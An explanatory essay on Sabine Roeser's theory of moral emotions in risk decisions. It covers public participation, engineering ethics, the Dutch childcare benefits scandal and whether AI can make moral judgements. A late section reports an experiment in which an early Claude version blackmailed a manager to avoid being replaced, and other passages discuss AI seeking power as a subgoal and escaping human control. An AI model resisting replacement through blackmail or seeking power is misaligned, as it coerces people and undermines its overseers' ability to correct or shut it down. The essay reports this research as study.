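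Steinert doubts that art reliably has this effect. He looked for a study showing that it makes people more compassionate and found none. Roeser replies that art is as fallible as any other source of insight and can manipulate people, so they need a setting to examine both the work and their own reactions. That seems right, but art also makes a possibility vivid without making it more likely, so it could encourage the probability neglect that worries Sunstein. Art can also reassure people without good reason. The artist William Verstraeten designed the bright orange exterior of the Dutch nuclear waste facility, which might prompt visitors to think about the waste or just make it look cheerful.

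Roeser also wants engineers to use their own emotions. She starts from value sensitive design, in which designers identify the values of the people a technology will affect and build these values in from the beginning. Roeser and Steinert add that designers' own values can influence a product without anyone noticing, and that designers' emotions can bring those values into the open. Roeser and Steinert give the example of an engineer who feels uncomfortable about a cost-cutting design choice because it might make the product less safe. They want companies to give staff a chance to raise such worries during the design process.

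The philosopher Michael Davis, whom they cite, thinks that an engineer should get angry when managers override a sound judgement, and that managers can tell from the anger how serious the matter is. But some people get angry easily and others hardly ever do, so managers could rely on this signal only if engineers' anger were well calibrated. Engineers may also be proud of what they have built, which could make them overlook a fault as easily as discomfort could help them notice one.

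Roeser and Steinert want engineering students to discuss emotions as well as ethical theory and cost-benefit analysis. They admit this is hard to turn into policy, because rules are general and emotions respond to the details of a case. Yet without rules, a university may never commit to the change. They see a similar problem in industry, where ethics is largely voluntary and can be mainly for show. They suggest regulators could require some companies to hold ethics reviews.

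### When emotions mislead

None of this helps if the emotions are mistaken. In a guide for decision-makers, the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) takes a view similar to Roeser's, that emotions carry valuable information but can also mislead people. A chair therefore needs some way to tell whether an emotion is informative or misleading.

Steinert and Roeser first ask whether an emotion is "fitting", meaning that its object is as the emotion presents it. Fear presents something as dangerous, so fear of a tiny, harmless dog is unfitting. But they warn against deciding this too quickly. Fear of a reactor may look unfitting given the accident statistics but still fit the way the government made the decision. When emotion and reasoned judgement conflict, either may be mistaken, or both may be right about different things.

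Steinert and Roeser then identify several ways emotions can complicate a public debate. One is that people are bad at predicting their own feelings. They overestimate how strongly they will react to events and underestimate how quickly they will recover from bad ones. This matters for a new technology because people have to judge it before they have lived with it. Villagers who expect to live in dread of a reactor may hardly think about it after a year. Steinert and Roeser suggest asking participants to write a short essay about the emotions they expect to have and then examine those predictions. This is sensible, but getting used to a reactor does not make people safer, so a mistaken prediction of dread does not show that the reactor is acceptable.

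People can also feel hopeful and afraid at once. A chair who presses them to choose one emotion may not learn that two of their values conflict. Steinert and Roeser suggest that researchers ask people to keep diaries of their emotions over a longer period, which a single meeting cannot replace.

Shared emotions seem the most dangerous. Anger can hold a protest group together and harden it against outsiders, and the group may keep its anger alive by ignoring evidence. Steinert and Roeser use the philosopher Mikko Salmela's example of a racist group whose contempt for immigrants follows from its values, but whose values depend on ignoring the facts. They propose making people aware of these dynamics, though only as a first step, and it does not seem enough. Roeser and Pesch hope that members of an audience will correct each other's biases, and think this can be more forceful than correction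 by an expert. That could work in a mixed group, but neighbours who are all angry may make each other angrier. Sunstein has argued in other work that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other.

Stains and Sarrouf (2022), who run such discussions, value strong emotion in dialogue but warn against letting people express it without limits. In *Hard to Say, Hard to Hear, Heart to Heart*, they rely on planning and facilitation to help participants regulate their emotions, alone and together. So the procedure probably depends a good deal on the facilitator's skill.

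Roeser's other safeguard is to use emotions to check emotions. For example, someone might feel ashamed of resenting a wind farm after realising that the alternative is a coal plant beside a poorer town. But shame needs checking as much as the emotion it is supposed to correct. Steinert and Roeser point out that shame and guilt make people conform to social norms about what they ought to feel. A resident may be ashamed of her anger only because her neighbours think anger is inappropriate, and then keep quiet about a real injustice.

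Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with, because much of it happens before the meeting. A company or campaign group can spend months showing people frightening or comforting pictures, and a chair then has one evening to ask questions. Steinert similarly says that Roeser's guidelines concern a one-off event. He asks how people could train their emotions over a longer period, and suggests evening classes, school lessons, or virtual reality in which users experience becoming homeless.

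Roeser agrees that emotional education should be part of the regular curriculum. She would include it in the teaching of politics, medicine, economics and technology, and not only as a separate subject. She compares it to Aristotle's idea that people acquire good character through habit, and says that families and schools already do some of this. She also recommends deliberation with others, art, and reflection on one's own emotions. These recommendations give a teacher no way to tell whether a student's emotions have become more accurate or only more like the teacher's. This is a practical consequence of the problem Hayenhjelm pointed out, that there is no independent test for correct emotions.

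### Do lay people need to be there?

Hayenhjelm also questions whether emotions give a good reason to include the public, and thinks there are better reasons. A decision cannot be democratically legitimate if it excludes the people it affects, and on some moral theories it cannot be right unless they could agree to it. These reasons apply whether or not the public has any special insight. If the aim is only to get moral emotions into the decision, experts could consult their own, and a single adviser with excellent judgement might be enough.

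Roeser accepts the democratic reasons and grants that "in theory one agent could grasp the moral truths". But she thinks that in practice everyone misses something and people in different positions notice different things. This fits her moral realism, because many considerations can bear on a single moral truth, and a varied group is more likely to find them all. Experts who work mainly with numbers are especially likely to overlook some.

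In Roeser's reply, the case for including lay people depends on how narrow the experts are. A risk agency that hired anthropologists and trained its engineers as she recommends would have less to learn from the public, so her argument would weaken as her reforms succeeded. The democratic argument does not depend on the experts being narrow, so Hayenhjelm seems right that it is the stronger reason for including lay people.

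But the democratic argument offers little guidance on what should happen once people are included. A government could give everyone a vote and never ask why they were afraid. Roeser's argument gives officials a reason to ask, because they may learn something relevant to the decision. The residents of Loppersum, who live above a gas field, had a right to a say even if they could tell the minister nothing new about the earthquakes, though they probably could.

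## What does her theory imply for artificial intelligence?

Like a nuclear reactor, AI poses risks, but organisations also use it to make judgements about people, such as who should get a loan or a job. Roeser's theory therefore bears on AI in two ways, which she set out in an October 2021 talk, *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Roeser, 2021). She argued that moral emotions can help people assess AI's risks, because they draw attention to matters such as fairness, dignity and autonomy. She also argued that AI lacks something that moral judgement needs. Human emotions, she said, "presumably by definition outperform artificial intelligence" in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these capacities depend on having a body and living in a particular situation.

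Either claim could be true without the other. Public anger about facial recognition might reveal an injustice even if a machine could have spotted it too. And machines might be hopeless at ethics even if the public's fears about them were mostly mistaken.

The claim about people's emotions extends what Roeser says about other technologies. In 2016 the journalist Addie Schulte interviewed her for an article whose title means "Afraid of robots? Use that fear!", according to the University of Groningen's *Article in 'de Correspondent'* (2016). The title, which is not hers, fits her view that fear is worth examining. The claim about machines needs more support. If humans are better "by definition", no experiment could show otherwise, but a hospital would still not know whether a machine would make worse decisions than its staff.

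### From needs to emotions

Roeser offered an argument four years later, in a paper with Maria Danielsen of UiT The Arctic University of Norway. Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, propose what they call the needs-values-emotions nexus. It has three parts, and they then apply it to AI:

1. **Needs.** The philosopher Soran Reader defined needs as requirements without which a being's existence is at risk. Human examples include physical health and some control over one's own life.
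2. **Values.** Needs give rise to values. People need attachments to others, for example, so they value trust.
3. **Emotions.** Values give rise to emotions. Here they follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks emotions are judgements about how things stand with what a person values. Grief, for instance, responds to the loss of an important relationship.
4. **AI.** An AI system has no body and no needs of its own. It therefore has no human values, and no emotions that could make it sensitive to them.

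They borrow an example from Nussbaum, who argued that a being that cannot die cannot be courageous, because courage is a way of facing death. They accept that people might partly delegate reasoning about economic values to AI, but they think AI cannot genuinely reason about morality, relationships or what makes a life go well.

Having needs isn't enough to have values, since a tomato plant needs water but values nothing. Danielsen and Roeser also say that AI lacks an "internal point-of-view", though they assert this more than they argue for it. Such a point of view seems to be what separates people from both plants and machines.

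One of the paper's reviewers asked whether an AI system might have needs after all, such as a need for data. Danielsen and Roeser reply that a car "needs" fuel too, but only because people need to get around. They then consider the view of some philosophers that advanced AI systems will adopt subgoals, such as getting money or power, because these help with almost any task. For example, a system told to reduce crime might seek power to do it. Danielsen and Roeser accept that such subgoals would play the same role for the system as needs do for people. But they say that any resulting values would not be moral ones, and that the subgoals would still make sense only in relation to human purposes, such as reducing crime.

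The first part of this reply is fairly convincing, since wanting power does not make anyone kind. The second part is weaker, because where a goal came from does not settle whose goal it is now. A child's ambitions can be her own even if they came from her parents.

Danielsen and Roeser conclude that decisions affecting human values "should at most be supported by AI, not replaced by it". They also want governments and businesses that use AI to meet strict requirements, and the people who oversee it to pay attention to compassion, care and feelings of responsibility.

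### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Danielsen and Roeser's main example is a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, and the tax office checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For years the office treated small errors as fraud and reclaimed the whole benefit. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes. In Danielsen and Roeser's account, the tax office built an AI system on racist assumptions, and the system singled out families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds, who had to repay enormous sums after tiny mistakes.

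The official reports attribute much less of this to the software. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the system in detail in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2013 the tax office used a model that learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see why those applications had scored so high.

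One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this discriminatory and unlawful and fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The tax office had dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors. Dual citizenship was never an indicator, and the model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch.

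Officials also ran their own searches by nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes one case in which the tax office responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens by investigating all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The repayments came from the law and how people applied it. The Venice Commission is a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) explains that the tax office read a 2005 act as "all or nothing". Parents who could not prove they had paid their own share in full had to return the whole year's benefit, in some cases about €30,000, and the demands could go back five years. The act had no workable exception for hardship. The table shows who or what was responsible for each step.

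| Step | Who or what was responsible |
|---|---|
| Choosing applications to check | The risk model, and officials who picked out others |
| Calling a parent a fraudster | Officials |
| Reclaiming a whole year's benefit over one error | The tax office's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019 |
| Refusing repayment in instalments | A blanket rule that treated any alleged fraudster who owed more than €3,000 as acting deliberately or with gross negligence |

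At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent staff about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. The Venice Commission reports that from 2012 to 2019 officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and that 94% of these labels were unjustified. Some of those people may have been receiving other benefits, but it seems likely that most of them came to the tax office's attention by some route other than the model. Amnesty International itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

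So the case is weak evidence that a machine's lack of emotion caused the problem. The officials, legislators and judges all had bodies, needs and feelings. A member of staff looked at each application the model selected, so the tax office was already nominally using AI to support human decisions rather than replace them. A more compassionate scoring system would not have changed the repayment rule.

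The law also did not force the tax office or the courts to act as they did. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), said the tax office had no legal duty to reclaim everything and the courts had no duty to let it. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, lists bad choices in making and applying the law first among its conclusions.

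Danielsen and Roeser see part of this. They write of "moral garbage in, moral garbage out", blame the authorities for not responding, and say that employees need the courage to resist unethical orders. The case therefore supports Roeser's claim about people much better than her claim about machines. An official who felt compassion for a family might have asked why it should lose its home over a missing signature. The tax office's way of working made compassion less likely, since staff received a score without reasons and parents who wanted to complain could reach only a call centre. Software can add to this distance between officials and families even when people make the final decision.

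But indignation about fraud is also a moral emotion, and it helped to cause the injustice. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently. The outcry was one reason the tax office became more aggressive, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Roeser would say that officials should have examined the indignation instead of acting on it, which is the purpose of emotional deliberation.

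Danielsen and Roeser also make an objection that does not depend on needs or emotions. The model assessed parents partly by what other people had done, which is how stereotypes work, and put them under suspicion before they had done anything wrong. The Dutch government's advisory commission on discrimination has a similar worry. In May 2026 it recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until there are safeguards, NL Times reported.

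### Having needs and understanding them

The benefits model could not have judged whether a repayment was fair, because it only estimated whether an application contained an error. Language models, which Danielsen and Roeser also have in mind, can at least discuss fairness, but that does not settle whether they can discuss it well without having needs.

People often understand needs they do not share. A vet can tell what a horse needs, and a doctor born unable to feel pain could still learn when a patient needs morphine. The nexus may even make such understanding easier to explain. If trust matters because human beings need attachments, then its importance follows from a fact about human beings that an outsider could learn.

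Roeser also faces a difficulty because she concedes that some moral intuitions may be purely rational. If some moral knowledge requires no emotion, a machine could lack emotion and still have moral knowledge. She could reply that AI has no rational intuitions either, because it understands nothing, but that would require a different argument, one not based on needs.

Recent experiments suggest that language models are good at recognising what people feel and need. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a described situation probably feels or how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. The same year, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 Americans rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame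 Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the advice of OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. They may have been responding to a pleasant style, so the ratings do not show that GPT-4o's advice was better.

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several AI models 22 dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a follow-up, most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, so rewording it could reverse their advice. This is a serious weakness, because someone who grasped what was at stake would not change their advice when the question was reworded. The models dated from 2024, and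 much more capable ones have since replaced them. The researchers traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which developers can change.

Other research bears on whether AI systems have anything like emotions. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, identified patterns of activity inside one version of it that corresponded to 171 emotion words. In one test, they had the model act as a company's email assistant and gave it information that it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Blackmail became more common when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern and less common when they strengthened the "calm" one.

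So language models can have internal states that influence their behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. The researchers did not conclude that Claude feels anything, and on Roeser's theory an emotion has to be felt. The patterns also mostly reflected the passage the model was working on, whereas grief can last for years because the loss is lasting. The experiment doesn't support the hope that emotion-like states would make AI more ethical, since "desperation" made Claude behave worse.

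Roeser's best reply is probably that the models' competence comes from the writing of people who had experienced hunger, grief and humiliation. Like the man who has only been told that tomatoes are red, the models would have some knowledge without full understanding. This suggests that they should do worst with wrongs that nobody has yet put into words. Researchers could test this by having a model predict what people will object to in a new technology, then comparing those predictions with people's actual objections after they have lived with the technology for a year.

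That reply would not have helped much in the benefits case. It is easy to see that a parent who cannot account for €10 should not have to repay €10,000, and a current language model would probably say so if asked. The families lacked someone who cared enough to act on it. Understanding people's needs does not guarantee such care, since a good confidence trickster also understands his victims' needs. Roeser could argue that only a being with feelings can care. But a family needs the system to treat them decently and to keep doing so under pressure, and people can test that without settling whether the system feels anything.

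There is also a simpler reason to keep people in charge of such decisions. A family that loses its income is entitled to an explanation from someone who can be held responsible and can apologise or resign, even if the software judges better than the officials.

### The nurse and the sedation alert

Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that she will use her own judgement. Bergamin and Roeser (2025), in *Technological mediation of emotional practices*, imagine a nurse who has learned to read the moods of a patient with early dementia. Her care home installs an AI system that predicts agitation, and she starts checking it at the beginning of each shift. One morning it flags the patient as high-risk and recommends sedation. The nurse suspects that he only needs a walk, but she follows the recommendation. He stays calm, and she wonders whether the system prevented a crisis or replaced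 a moment of care.

Eliana Bergamin, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, and Roeser use "emotional attunement" to mean the habits of feeling and response that people build up with each other. An "emotional glitch" is friction that appears when a new technology disturbs these habits. The nurse's unease is a good example, though they tell her story before introducing the term. People usually adapt to a new device without noticing how it has changed them, and a glitch gives them a chance to notice. The nurse might realise, for instance, that she now looks at the dashboard before she looks at the patient.

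A glitch does not show that the change is bad. In another of Danielsen and Roeser's examples, a man recovering from surgery tells his nurse that he feels fine. An AI system detects that he slept badly and was under stress, so the nurse stays to talk, and he admits that he is in pain and did not want to be a burden. The system has no needs of its own, yet it helped the nurse notice what he needed. Danielsen and Roeser could answer that it only detected signs of distress and that the nurse understood them, but she would not have asked without the alert.

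Bergamin and Roeser leave open whether such changes are for better or worse, and they admit that they do not yet know how to recognise glitches in practice. They suggest that philosophers observe everyday care. The care home could also try a walk first on some mornings and see how often the patient becomes agitated. It should do this soon, because after a year the nurse may be used to sedating him and no longer feel uneasy, which would not mean that her unease had been mistaken.

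### Art about AI, and the fear of extinction

Most people have less experience of AI than the nurse has of her patient, and Danielsen and Roeser think art can help them imagine what AI might do. Their example is *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. A scientist called Mx is writing an encyclopedia article about the future of vision with the help of a language model, Triple Star. She looks forward to "clear sight", when technology will form images directly in the brain by calculation. Eyes will wither away and everyone will see everything the same way. Mx is delighted because she thinks personal viewpoints get in the way of objective knowledge.

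Danielsen and Roeser interpret the play as taking this ideal of objectivity to an absurd conclusion. They think a listener may fear losing something essential to being human, and that this fear can help her recognize what she values about seeing for herself. They do not report how audiences reacted, and some listeners might agree with Mx. The play also mainly criticizes a picture of AI as pure calculation, which fits a risk score better than a chatbot that talks readily about feelings. A smaller detail is more relevant to today's chatbots. When Mx tries to discuss something with Triple Star, it sometimes just repeats what she said earlier, and chatbots that agree too readily with their users have since become a problem.

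Danielsen and Roeser mention existential risk from AI only in their introduction. They report that leading developers and philosophers think AI could pose such risks, and that some of them have proposed a moratorium on its development. Critics respond that these warnings add to the hype and distract from more mundane problems that need attention sooner, and Danielsen and Roeser do not say which side is right.

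Roeser's method would treat fear of AI like fear of a nuclear reactor, since people may have different concerns in mind. Some would say that AI will probably escape human control, and they would need the best available evidence on how likely that is. Others might object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without their permission. A lower estimate of the risk would not fully answer that objection.
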